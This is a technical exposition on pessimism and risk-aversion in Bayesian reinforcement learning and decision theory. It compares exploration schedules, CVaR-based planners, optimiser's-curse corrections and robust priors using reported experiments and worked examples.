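The schedule starts with a low, cautious percentile for most actions because their counts are similar at first. The percentile then rises to an optimistic level soonest for the actions the learner has neglected, which stops the learner from getting stuck. Familiar actions keep a low percentile for longer, but their posteriors are narrow, so the penalty on them is small.

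Song and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over the prior, grows as √T apart from logarithmic factors. They suggest δ = 1/√(number of states × number of actions) to match the best known rate for similar methods. For the frozen lake this is 1/8, which puts every action at about the 91st percentile in the first episode, so the learner starts out optimistic. A larger δ makes the learner cautious early on but weakens the bound. With δ = 1, the corresponding term in the bound is eight times larger than with δ = 1/8.

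The early caution also provides only a weak guarantee. Song and colleagues prove that, with posterior probability at least (1 − a)ˢ, a policy's true value is at least its penalised value in every state, where a is the quantile level used at each step and s is the number of states. With 16 states and a = 0.2, this bound is only 2.8 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would require a to be about 0.007. The actual probability may be much higher than the bound.

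The experiments compare the schedule with fixed percentiles and with posterior sampling, the counterpart of Thompson sampling for Markov decision processes. In RiverSwim, the agent can collect a reward of 0.005 at its starting point or swim against the current to a much larger reward at the other end. With ten positions, agents with fixed levels at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles all stay near the start, and their regret grows almost linearly. The 50th percentile carries almost no penalty, so removing the penalty is not enough to make an agent explore. The agent with the schedule reaches the far end and has lower regret than posterior sampling.

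Early caution helps on a version of the lake with a tempting shortcut that usually leads into a hole. All the fixed levels have lower regret than posterior sampling. The 30th percentile generally does better than the median and can also do better than the 10th. The schedule again has lower regret than posterior sampling, so it performs well both where caution is harmful and where it is useful.

A schedule can also only postpone the losses from exploration. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a learner that starts with 1,000 past observations of ten options and plays 100,000 more rounds. The learner scores each option by its average reward plus w times its uncertainty, and w moves from −1 to 1 gradually or all at once. In both cases, regret rises suddenly when the learner first switches from pessimism to optimism.

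If a learner can find out about an option only by trying it, delaying the trial does not make it safer and leaves fewer rounds to use the result. Early caution followed by exploration makes more sense if the cautious actions also provide information about the ones avoided. For example, an agent can learn how often it slips by moving on safe parts of the lake.

The algorithm of Sentenac and colleagues shows how a known horizon can reverse the order, so that exploration comes before caution. Before each exploratory choice, it calculates whether playing cautiously from then on would still keep its total reward close to a safe benchmark. It explores while there is room to do so, which it tracks as a budget, and otherwise chooses the option with the highest lower confidence bound. In one simulation, ten options with a success rate of 0.5 each have 200 past observations, and ten others have none.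 One of the unobserved options has a success rate of 0.75, and the other nine have a rate of 0.25. With 200 rounds to play, the algorithm explores first, runs out of budget and becomes cautious. With 2,000 rounds, it finds the better option and never needs to switch to caution.

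## What the penalty costs and buys when the prior is right

Schedules like these change when a learner is cautious. If the prior is right, meaning that the truth is a random draw from it, none of them can raise the learner's average reward above that of the risk-neutral Bayesian policy, though a penalty can improve the worst outcomes.

### No policy earns more on average

A policy specifies an action for every possible history. Let V_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when the truth is θ. Under the prior b₀, the policy's overall expected reward is

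W(π) = Σ b₀(θ) V_θ(π),

summed over the possible values of θ. By definition, the risk-neutral Bayesian policy has the highest W of all policies. Any penalised policy is one of those policies, so its W is the same or lower. The penalty affects which policy the decision maker chooses, but it does not appear in W.

Choosing actions at random, as Thompson sampling does, cannot raise the maximum W, because a random policy's W is an average of the W values of deterministic policies. The Bellman equation finds this maximum because, when the truth is drawn from the prior, the posterior gives the correct probability of each next result.

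The argument concerns the average over all the worlds that the prior allows, and a penalised policy can do better in many of them. In the earlier ten-round example, the known option succeeds with probability 0.55 and the new one with an unknown probability p, uniform between 0 and 1. Compared with never trying the new option, trying it once and keeping it only after a success changes the expected number of successes by

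(p − 0.55)(1 + 9p).

Never trying is better when p is below 0.55, which happens in 55 percent of worlds. But it gains at most about one success in those worlds and loses up to 4.5 in the others. A simulation with a single true p could therefore make either policy look better, regardless of which is better on average.

### An opponent with a limited budget

Rigter and colleagues study an agent that maximises its average total reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes, so the penalty covers both posterior uncertainty and outcome noise. They prove that this average equals the agent's expected reward against an imagined opponent who can make bad models more likely, and bad luck more likely within each model. The opponent can multiply the probability of any combination of model and sequence of events by at most 1/q.

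At q = 0.2 the limit is 5, as in the earlier account of the tail score. If the opponent makes a bad model 2.5 times as likely, it can therefore make an unlucky sequence under that model at most twice as likely.

The planner treats the problem as a game between the agent and an opponent, which changes the probabilities of the possible next states after each of the agent's actions. If the opponent makes a state twice as likely and the agent reaches it, the tail share doubles and the opponent's remaining budget halves.

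An exact solution would have to cover every history and every possible change. Rigter and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random futures and concentrates on promising choices. The tree alternates between the agent's action, the opponent's change and the random next state. The search favours actions with a high upper confidence bound on their value and changes with a low lower confidence bound. Because the opponent has infinitely many possible changes, the search starts with one and adds others slowly, reaching about ten at a point in the tree with 100,000 visits. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which change to add next. The agent runs 100,000 simulations before its first action and 25,000 before each later one.

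### A betting game and a drive

In the first test problem, the agent starts with 10 and plays six rounds of a game. In each round it can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, if it has the money, and it wins or loses that amount. The prior for the probability of winning has a mean of 10/11 but the weight of only one observation. After one win, the predicted probability of another is 21/22. After one loss, the predicted probability of a win is 10/22, so the game looks slightly unfavourable.

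In the second, a car drives to a destination along four types of road. The agent does not know how often each type is fast, medium or slow. A highway section takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, respectively, and a lane section takes 7, 7 or 8. Under the prior, one section in six is slow, so a highway section takes 4.25 units on average and a lane section about 7.2. One slow highway section raises the expected time of the next to 8.3, which makes the lane look better. The agent earns 80 for arriving, minus the time taken.

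Rigter and colleagues ran each planner for 2,000 episodes and drew a new truth from the prior for every episode, so the prior was right by construction.

| Problem | Planner | Mean reward | Average of worst fifth | Average of worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Risk-neutral | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Betting | q = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Betting | q = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
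| Driving | Risk-neutral | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Driving | q = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Driving | q = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

In the betting game, the planner with q = 0.2 gives up 12.5 in mean reward to raise the worst-fifth average by 3.0, a gain of only about two standard errors. The planner gives up less for each point of protection in the driving task, because the car can take a safe route and still reach its destination, while the gambler can be safe only by not playing. At q = 0.2, the driving planner loses 1.9 points of mean reward for each point added to the worst-fifth average, and at q = 0.03, it loses about 1.1 for each point added to the worst-3-percent average.

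The agent with q = 0.03 in effect never bets. It would lose its first bet with probability 1/11, or 9 percent, so the worst 3 percent of outcomes would all include that loss. The game would then look unfavourable, and the agent could not expect to win the money back. Because it does not bet, it never finds out whether the game is favourable, although the prior probability that it is favourable is 93 percent.

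Choosing q too low makes the agent so cautious that the user can end up worse off even in fairly bad cases. The agent with q = 0.03 refuses to bet, so its worst-fifth average is only 10.00, compared with 17.07 for the risk-neutral agent.

Another planner in the comparison replaced the unknown probabilities with their prior means and penalised only noise. At q = 0.03 it averaged 0.00 in the worst 3 percent of betting games. Because it ignored posterior uncertainty, it greatly underestimated the chance of a run of losses. If the probability of winning were known to be 10/11, the chance of losing the first two bets would be 0.8 percent. Under the prior it is 5 percent, because a first loss is evidence that the game is bad.

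*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) also reports that planning with a tail average applied at every step gives lower tail risk than risk-neutral planning. Its agents cannot observe the full state, which makes their problem a more general version of the Bayes-adaptive one.

### How close the planners come to the best policy

The planners are approximate, so the table does not show the exact trade-off. In the betting game, the risk-neutral planner is very close to optimal. Betting 10 every round until the money runs out earns 59.5 on average, by exact calculation. This plan ends with 70 in 80 percent of games and with nothing in 11 percent.

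The risk-neutral planner does less well in the driving task. Rigter and colleagues also trained policies by gradually adjusting their parameters to improve the tail average. One of these, trained for q = 0.2, had a mean reward of 51.78, about three standard errors above the risk-neutral planner's 50.16. No policy can have a higher mean reward than the exact risk-neutral policy, so the planner must have fallen short of it. The trained policy also had a higher worst-fifth average, 24.88 compared with 21.46. Some of the improvement in the tail may therefore be possible with little or no loss of mean reward.

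The cautious planners can also fail to maximise the tail average correctly. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that this happens if the search does not find the opponent's best changes, because the agent then prepares for the wrong ones. The method was also hard to extend beyond these small problems.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that adding the tail share to the state gives the correct score for a fixed policy, but can fail when the planner uses it to choose a policy, however finely it divides the possible tail shares. Rigter and colleagues' game relies on this method.

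For example, suppose q = 0.5 and chance puts the agent in state A or state B with equal probability. B pays 0. In A, the agent can accept a sure −1 or take a gamble that pays 2 or −2 with equal probability. Either choice gives a worst-half average of −1. But the planner lets the agent choose after the opponent has divided the tail share between the states. The gamble is better when A receives a large share, and the sure −1 is better when A receives a small one. Because the agent can adapt to each division, the planner values the problem at −0.67. It would therefore reject a sure −0.8 in favour of a problem worth −1.

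Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that there may be no single policy of this kind that is best for every initial tail share, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution. Hau and colleagues note that methods avoid the error if they add the reward earned so far to the state instead of the tail share. These findings do not change the rewards measured in the 2,000 episodes, but better policies may exist at the same q.

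### When the trade is worth making

A lower mean is easier to accept when the decision maker acts only once. Over 100 independent betting games, each with its own probability of winning, the risk-neutral planner would earn about 5,900 in total and the cautious planner (q = 0.2) about 4,700. Judging by the spread in the experiments, this difference is more than four standard deviations, so the cautious planner would almost never earn more, and someone who cares about the total has little reason to use it.

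If all 100 games share one unknown probability, the risk no longer averages out. There is a 7 percent chance that the game is unfavourable, in which case it is unfavourable for every player. A drug given to thousands of patients presents the same problem, because a mistaken belief about its average effect applies to all of them. A company that installs one policy in every car it sells is also making something close to a one-off decision, unless it can change the policy after the first results.

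Irreversible harm can also justify giving up some mean reward. Rigter describes a treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few, and suggests letting patients choose according to their own attitude to risk. If the harm rules out later treatments, its effects may last beyond the period the model covers, as may the effects of financial ruin. A risk-neutral policy accounts for ruin only to the extent that the reward includes what the person can no longer do afterwards.

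Avoiding ruin need not cost much, however. Suppose the gambler bets 5 in the first round and 10 in later rounds, but stops as soon as she is down to 5. She never ends with less than 5, and her mean is 54.9. This is 8 percent below the mean from betting 10 until the money runs out, whereas the planner with q = 0.03 falls 83 percent below it. If ruin is her only concern, keeping a reserve protects her while giving up much less of the mean than a severe penalty on the tail.

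### Utility function or separate penalty

Defenders of expected utility reply that such stakes belong in the utility function. If losing her last 10 matters more to the gambler than winning another 10, her utility function should give the loss more weight, and she should maximise its average. With a utility of log w for final wealth w, she would never risk everything. She would still play, because the plan with a reserve is worth as much to her as a sure 43.8, and refusing to bet is worth only 10. The optimality proof applies to utility as well as to reward, so if the utility function describes everything she cares about, a separate penalty cannot raise her expected utility.

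The opposing view is that a utility function cannot express every reasonable attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of none or two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but cares more about being sure of getting one. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, which is wrong for the second person.

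The same article gives Matthew Rabin's result that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. A penalty avoids this. Someone who subtracts 0.05 standard deviations from the mean refuses the first bet but accepts the second if the prize exceeds about $1,105.

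Maurice Allais proposed in 1953 that the value of a gamble should depend on its standard deviation and skewness as well as its expected utility. Lara Buchak's later theory instead gives extra weight to worse outcomes according to their rank. The worst-tail average is an extreme case of this weighting, with equal weight on the worst fraction q of outcomes and none on the rest.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows, mainly by describing outcomes more fully. For example, winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing, so the two can have different utilities. Critics object that if any difference in circumstances can count as a different outcome, the theory no longer rules anything out. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What Is Risk Aversion?*,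 take a position between the two, keeping attitudes to risk inside the utility function but letting people have desires about chances as well as about what happens.

The policy with the best tail average of rewards also maximises expected utility for a particular utility function. Lin and colleagues' formula turns the tail average of costs into an ordinary expectation once the threshold is fixed. In Hau and colleagues' version for rewards, that expectation is an expected utility in which each unit of reward below the threshold counts 1/q times and reward above it adds nothing. But the threshold depends on the problem, so a person who keeps the same q has different utility functions in different problems.

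A utility function that places no value on reward above a threshold is also unlikely to describe what most people want. But this indifference makes it possible to recover some of the lost expected reward. Rigter shows that several policies can share the best tail average, and gives a method for finding the one with the highest expected reward when the model is known.

The reply from utility works less well against a penalty on posterior uncertainty alone. Suppose one urn holds five red and five black balls, another holds an unknown mixture, and a single ball will be drawn. If the prior treats the colours alike, a bet on red has the same chance of winning with either urn, so no utility function of the reward gives a reason to prefer the known one, but someone who penalises only posterior uncertainty will still prefer it. Defenders of this preference say it makes little sense to act confidently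 on a made-up prior, but this does not apply when the prior is right. Critics also say that people who depart from expected utility may change their plans later or refuse free information.

When the prior is right, there is a strong case for putting the stakes in the utility function if the decision maker can say how bad the bad outcomes are. If she cannot, a tail penalty is a workable substitute, but she should compare what she would give up by using it with what she would give up by using a direct safeguard such as the gambler's reserve.

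### Agents trained with bad luck

An agent can also become cautious without a penalty in its objective. Earlier work had shown that neural networks with memory, trained on many decision problems to maximise reward, come to act like the risk-neutral Bayesian policy, even though nobody programs them to compute a posterior. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained such agents to be risk-averse by making bad outcomes more likely during training. The simulator drew several possible next states and chose among them with probabilities proportional to exp(−λV), where V was the agent's own estimate of each state's value.

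At λ = 1, an even chance of winning or losing 1 becomes an 88 percent chance of losing. The pessimistic reading of the entropic score uses the same reweighting but includes a term that adds back half of the reduction. Without that term, the agent learns to value an option at roughly its mean minus λ times its variance for small λ.

The agents then chose between two urns of ten marbles. Red marbles gave a reward of −1, white 0 and green 1. During training, one urn held marbles of a single colour and the other held a mixture. In the tests, the marbles in the single-colour urn were always white. When the agents could see the contents of both urns, those with λ = 1 chose the white urn most of the time, and those with lower λ chose the mixed urn more often.

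In another experiment, the urns' contents were hidden and the agents had 20 draws to learn about them. Both the risk-neutral and the risk-averse agents always chose the uniform urn first, which is sensible because one draw reveals everything about it. They differed only in later draws, when the agents with λ = 1 tended to stay with the white urn. Choices changed little after about the eighth draw.

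Thirty of the 66 possible mixtures have more green marbles than red. If all 66 are equally likely, an agent that always stays with the white urn earns on average 0.19 less per draw than one that knows the contents of both urns.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to respond to unfamiliar situations. They first trained a group of networks on familiar marbles, then trained another network to choose actions using the group's estimates, which tend to differ for anything new. If new marbles had given low rewards during this second stage, the agent avoided marbles of a colour it had never seen. In a grid task where agents collected marbles, this also made it slightly worse at collecting the familiar green ones, because it had more obstacles to avoid. The agent was trained only to maximise expected reward. It became cautious without a penalty because its experience suggested that unfamiliar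 marbles were bad.

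## What happens when the prior or the estimate is wrong

If the truth is a random draw from the prior, it can be proved that no policy earns more on average than the risk-neutral Bayesian policy. But many decision makers have a poor prior, or ignore priors and act on an estimate from the data. Penalising uncertainty can then raise their actual average reward, usually by correcting for optimism, but it lowers that reward if their beliefs are already too pessimistic.

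### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a firm can keep a known process worth 1 or adopt one of ten new ones. Their true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm tests each new process once, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is 2.18, but the process that produced it is worth only 1.09. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the process with the highest one has probably had a lucky test as well as a high value. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

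A correct posterior mean already allows for the luck in the winner's estimate. Here the prior and the test are equally precise, so the posterior mean is half the estimate, which gives the right average of 1.09 for the winner. A firm that uses the posterior mean adopts the best new process only if its estimate exceeds 2, which happens 56 percent of the time. A firm that trusts the raw estimates adopts it if the estimate exceeds 1, which happens 94 percent of the time.

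| How the firm scores a new process | Adopts the best one if its estimate exceeds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 | 1.13 |
| Raw estimate minus 1 standard error | 2 | 1.21 |
| Raw estimate minus 2 standard errors | 3 | 1.12 |
| Correct posterior mean | 2 | 1.21 |
| Correct posterior mean minus 1 posterior standard deviation | 3.41 | 1.07 |

Subtracting one standard error from the raw estimates produces the same choices as the correct posterior mean, so the penalty makes up for the missing prior. Subtracting two standard errors is slightly worse than applying no penalty. If the firm already uses the correct posterior mean, any penalty that changes its choice lowers its average reward.

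Subtracting one standard error gives the same decisions as using the posterior mean only if the known process is worth 1. If it were worth 2, the firm should adopt a new process only when the estimate exceeds 4, so it would have to subtract two standard errors. This is because the posterior mean reduces high estimates by more than low ones, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. A firm that can work out a reasonable prior should therefore use it. The estimates can help the firm do this. Across many new processes, their variance would be close to 2, of which test error contributes 1 and true differences between the processes contribute the rest.

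Every test in this example is equally noisy, so all five rules rank the new processes in the same order and differ only in when they choose the known one. When some tests are noisier than others, choosing by raw estimates also tends to select the processes with the noisiest tests, as with the employment services in Chernozhukov and colleagues' budget example.

### Priors that are too optimistic or too pessimistic

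A firm that applies Bayes' rule to a wrong prior can make the same mistake. If its prior mean is 1 instead of 0, its posterior mean exceeds 1 whenever the estimate does, so it makes the same choices as the firm that uses raw estimates and earns 1.13 on average. Subtracting 0.71 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean moves the threshold back to 2 and the average reward back to 1.21.

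If the prior mean is −1, the firm waits for an estimate above 3 and earns 1.12. The same penalty raises the threshold to 4 and lowers the reward to 1.03. A penalty always makes the firm more cautious, so it can correct only one of these two errors.

When the decision maker can learn only by trying an option, pessimism is also harder to discover than optimism, because it can prevent the trial that would reveal it. Planning ahead gives her some protection. Suppose the known option pays 1 per round, the new one has a prior standard deviation of 1, one trial reveals its value and the discount factor is 0.9. A risk-neutral decision maker who plans ahead tries the new option if her prior mean is above 0.10. A myopic one who subtracts one standard deviation from her prior mean tries it only if that mean is above 2. She would refuse an option that she correctly expects to pay 1.5, and a pessimistic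 prior would make a trial even less likely.

### Betting and ordering stock

Lin and colleagues tested their step-by-step penalty against a policy that treats the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the past data most probable, as exact. In one test, a gambler stakes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 in each of six rounds. A win pays twice the stake and a loss forfeits it, so betting makes money on average if the win rate is above one third. The prior gives equal weight to six win rates between 0.1 and 0.9. The true rate is 0.45, so always staking 5 gains 10.5 on average over the six rounds.

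Lin and colleagues ran each policy on 100 sets of past results. They report costs, so their −7.83 is a mean win of 7.83. The table gives mean winnings, with the variance across data sets in brackets.

| Policy | 5 past results | 10 past results | 100 past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, q = 0.6 | 7.83 (14.67) | 8.82 (9.92) | 9.26 (7.51) |
| Point estimate | 5.88 (54.12) | 6.30 (26.46) | 9.45 (9.92) |
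| Worst case | 0.10 (1.09) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The penalised gambler does better with little data. With 100 past results, its mean is lower by 0.19, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either mean. The worst-case gambler assumes the least favourable win rate in a sample from the posterior and hardly ever bets.

In the other test, a warehouse manager orders stock for six periods and pays 4 for each unit left over and 6 for each unit short. With ten past observations and a true average demand of 12, the penalised policy has a mean cost of 81.63 and a variance of 5.15. The point-estimate policy has a mean of 84.44 and a variance of 54.17, while the worst-case policy always costs 99.77.

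At a win rate of 0.45 the largest bet is always the right one, so the only possible mistake is to bet too little, and the penalty can't have helped by preventing rash bets. With ten past results, the point-estimate gambler refused to bet in 40 of the 100 data sets because fewer than a third of the past results in those sets were wins. That gambler never updates the estimate, so the refusal lasts all six rounds. The penalised gambler may also refuse at first, but she updates her beliefs after each round and starts betting if the results improve. Lin and colleagues also credit this updating.

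A risk-neutral Bayesian gambler would also update, but the comparison does not include one. She sees every outcome whether or not she bets, so she has no reason to bet just to learn, and she stakes 5 whenever her posterior mean for the win rate exceeds one third. An exact calculation over all possible sets of five past outcomes gives her results and those of the other two.

| Policy | Mean winnings | Variance across data sets |
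|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral Bayesian | 8.77 | 7.0 |
| Point estimate | 7.81 | 21.0 |
| Penalised, q = 0.6 | 7.24 | 11.4 |

The risk-neutral Bayesian gambler has both the highest mean and the lowest variance. The penalty still gives steadier results than the point estimate, but no longer a higher mean.

The published figures differ partly because the random data sets were unusually misleading. A mean of 5.88 for the point-estimate policy implies 44 refusals in 100, when about 26 would be normal. The published variance of 54.12 is also puzzling, because a policy that wins either 0 or 10.5 on average cannot have a variance above 27.6. Lin and colleagues' solver also rounds the posterior to a coarse grid, which could change some of the penalised gambler's bets.

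Both experiments also leave out the main drawback of caution, which is lost information, because neither the manager nor the gambler learns less by being careful. The gambler was tested only at win rates of 0.45 and 0.55, which both favour her, whereas a penalty protects her when the rate is below one third.

### Comparisons with a risk-neutral Bayesian policy

Two later experiments include the missing baseline. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, apply the tail average once, to the expected total cost under each possible model. Their agent crosses a five-by-five frozen lake with six holes. The probabilities of slipping and of escaping from a hole on each attempt are unknown, and both have uniform priors. The agent chooses a policy from past data and then keeps it. The best route avoids the holes if escape is difficult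 and crosses them if it is easy.

With five past observations, the average costs over 50 data sets were as follows.

| Policy | Escape probability 0.02 | Escape probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral Bayesian, q = 1 | 33.89 | 10.32 |
| Penalised, q = 0.5 | 33.10 | 10.52 |
| Penalised, q = 0.1 | 32.85 | 11.72 |
| Point estimate | 37.06 | 11.67 |

When escape is difficult, the best possible cost is 32.50. Even with no penalty, using the whole posterior instead of a point estimate removes about 70 percent of the excess cost. Adding the penalty with q = 0.1 removes about three quarters of the rest. The penalty helps because escape is much harder than the agent expected. The uniform prior gives only a 2 percent chance that the escape probability is 0.02 or less.

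When the escape probability is 0.7, slightly better than the prior mean of 0.5, the same penalty raises the average cost by 1.40. With 50 observations, the average costs of the three Bayesian policies differ by at most 0.05 on each lake, so the tail share makes almost no difference.

*Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin and Zhou, 2023) reports a similar change as the amount of data varies. It uses the step-by-step penalty to plan a route and tests each policy on 200 data sets.

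| Policy | Mean cost, 10 observations | Worst fifth of data sets, 10 observations | Mean cost, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral Bayesian | 70.06 | 82.06 | 64.15 |
| Penalised, q = 0.2 | 66.02 | 75.50 | 65.17 |
| Penalised, q = 0.05 | 67.51 | 73.72 | 65.18 |
| Worst case | 79.43 | 80.60 | 65.22 |
| Point estimate | 82.59 | 92.46 | 64.31 |

With ten observations, the penalty with q = 0.2 lowers the mean cost by 4, or about six standard errors. Lin and Zhou tested every policy on the same true system, which happens to be one where caution helps.

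With 1,000 observations, the penalised policies cost about 1 more than the risk-neutral one. Lin and Zhou explain that a more cautious agent gives up the chance of a route with less traffic. But after so many observations, the posterior should be very narrow and the policies nearly identical. Some of the difference may therefore come from the solver, which represents each posterior as a mixture of a limited set of other posteriors.

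### Learning from fixed data

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, measured how much a penalty helps a learner that must choose actions using only a fixed dataset. The simulated task has four actions, and the fourth is the worst on average and makes up only 3 percent of the task's data. The learner also has data from five related tasks and decides which of them to use.

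Guo's learner models the long-run value of each action with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This gives a posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ for every action in every state. Two versions of the learner use the same fitted posterior and differ only in how they choose an action. One picks the action with the highest μ, and the other picks the action with the highest μ − 0.75σ. The gain is the increase in the average true value of the chosen action, over 30 simulated sets of tasks.

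| Observations per task | Gain from the penalty | Fourth action chosen, using μ | Fourth action chosen, using μ − 0.75σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.053 | 49% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.042 | 43% | 23% |
| 80 | 0.034 | 29% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.021 | 12% | 3% |
| 170 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.1% |

With the smallest sample, choosing by μ falls short of the best action by 0.118 on average, and the penalty reduces this shortfall to 0.065. At this sample size, the task's own data contain about one observation of the fourth action, yet the learner without a penalty picks it almost half the time.

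Much of this is due to the prior, which gives every action a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true values average roughly −0.25 for the three common actions and −0.45 for the fourth. With data, the estimates for the common actions fall towards their true values, while the estimate for the fourth stays near 0, making that action look better than the rest. The penalty lowers the score of an untested action to about −0.375, which is usually below the others. A prior mean of −0.3 would probably have prevented many of the same mistakes without a penalty. The gain of 0.053 therefore reflects how optimistic this prior was, and a learner with a better prior should expect a smaller gain.

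### When the posterior is too narrow

A penalty based on σ can correct an error only if σ is large where the error is. In another of Guo's comparisons, the learner used the data from all five related tasks, which gave it six times as many observations as a learner that used only the target task. It applied the same penalty but chose worse actions on average at every sample size. With 80 observations per task, it was worse by more than 0.01 in 21 of the 30 runs.

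In two of the related tasks, the fourth action is much better than in the target task. The model assumes that values in different tasks are highly correlated, so the extra data move its estimates in the wrong direction and also narrow the posterior, which reduces the penalty. Guo's main method checks whether each related task improves predictions of target data that the learner has set aside. This lowered the number of clearly worse runs from 21 to 8 with 80 observations, and from 8 to none with 170. The check works because it compares the model with data from the target, while σ only describes how uncertain the model is if its assumptions are right.

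Underestimating noise has a similar effect. Suppose the firm with ten new processes has the correct prior but thinks its tests have a noise standard deviation of 0.2, when the true figure is 1. It adopts the best new process if the estimate exceeds 1.04, and earns 1.13 on average. Its posterior standard deviation is only 0.20, so a penalty with k = 1 raises the threshold to just 1.24 and the average reward to 1.15. The firm would need a k of about 4.7 to reach the right threshold.

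Errors shared by many observations are worse because more data do not remove them. Suppose 100 measurements each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that leaves out the shared error gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.1, although the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.5. With 10,000 measurements, the posterior standard deviation falls to about 0.01, but the actual error hardly changes.

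The penalty can even lead the decision maker to choose an option she has overestimated. Suppose she estimates from biased data that a familiar option yields 1.0, with σ = 0.1, when it really yields 0.5. She correctly expects a new option to yield 1.1, with σ = 0.5. Without a penalty she chooses the new option, but with any k above 0.25 she chooses the familiar one.

### Guarding against a set of priors

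The tail average already allows for some error in the posterior, because it is the expected reward under a pessimistic reweighting of that posterior. Wang and colleagues use the general version of this result, in which every coherent risk measure is the worst-case expected reward over some set of reweighted posteriors. But reweighting cannot give probability to a value that the prior excluded. The gambler's prior contains no win rate below 0.1, so if the true rate were 0.05, no choice of q would make her consider it.

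A decision maker who distrusts her prior can instead write down several priors, update each with the same data, and score an option by its lowest posterior mean. Suppose her priors for an option's average reward are normal with standard deviation 1 and means ranging from 1 below to 1 above a central value, and the noise in each observation also has standard deviation 1. After n observations, the lowest posterior mean is 1/(1 + n) below the central one. For comparison, the last row gives a penalty of half a posterior standard deviation under the central prior.

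| Observations | 0 | 3 | 15 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction from the set of priors | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| Penalty of 0.5σ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.050 |

Using a set of priors is more cautious than the penalty at the start and less cautious later. The effect of a wrong prior mean falls as 1/n, but the penalty also covers sampling error, which falls only as 1/√n. Neither approach helps with the common measurement error described above, because the model of the data is wrong there, though the prior may be correct.

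Some robust methods do not use a prior at all. Wang and colleagues tested one that starts from the point estimate and plans for the worst model within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. On the lake with easy escape, its average costs for three sizes of this set were:

| Divergence allowed | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 11.2 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| 50 observations | 10.9 | 21.0 | 23.5 |

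The risk-neutral Bayesian policy has a cost of 10.3 in both cases. With the larger sets, ten times as much data brings no improvement, because the sets stay the same size however much the agent observes. Even on the lake with difficult escape, where caution helps, the robust method has a cost of at least 35.2 with five observations, compared with 33.9 for the risk-neutral Bayesian policy.

Lin and colleagues describe another approach, by Sharma and co-authors, that protects against an incorrect prior by treating planning as a game against an opponent. Any such method needs a limit on how bad the opponent, or the worst prior, can be. A limit that is too pessimistic can stop the decision maker from ever leaving a known option, just as a penalty can.
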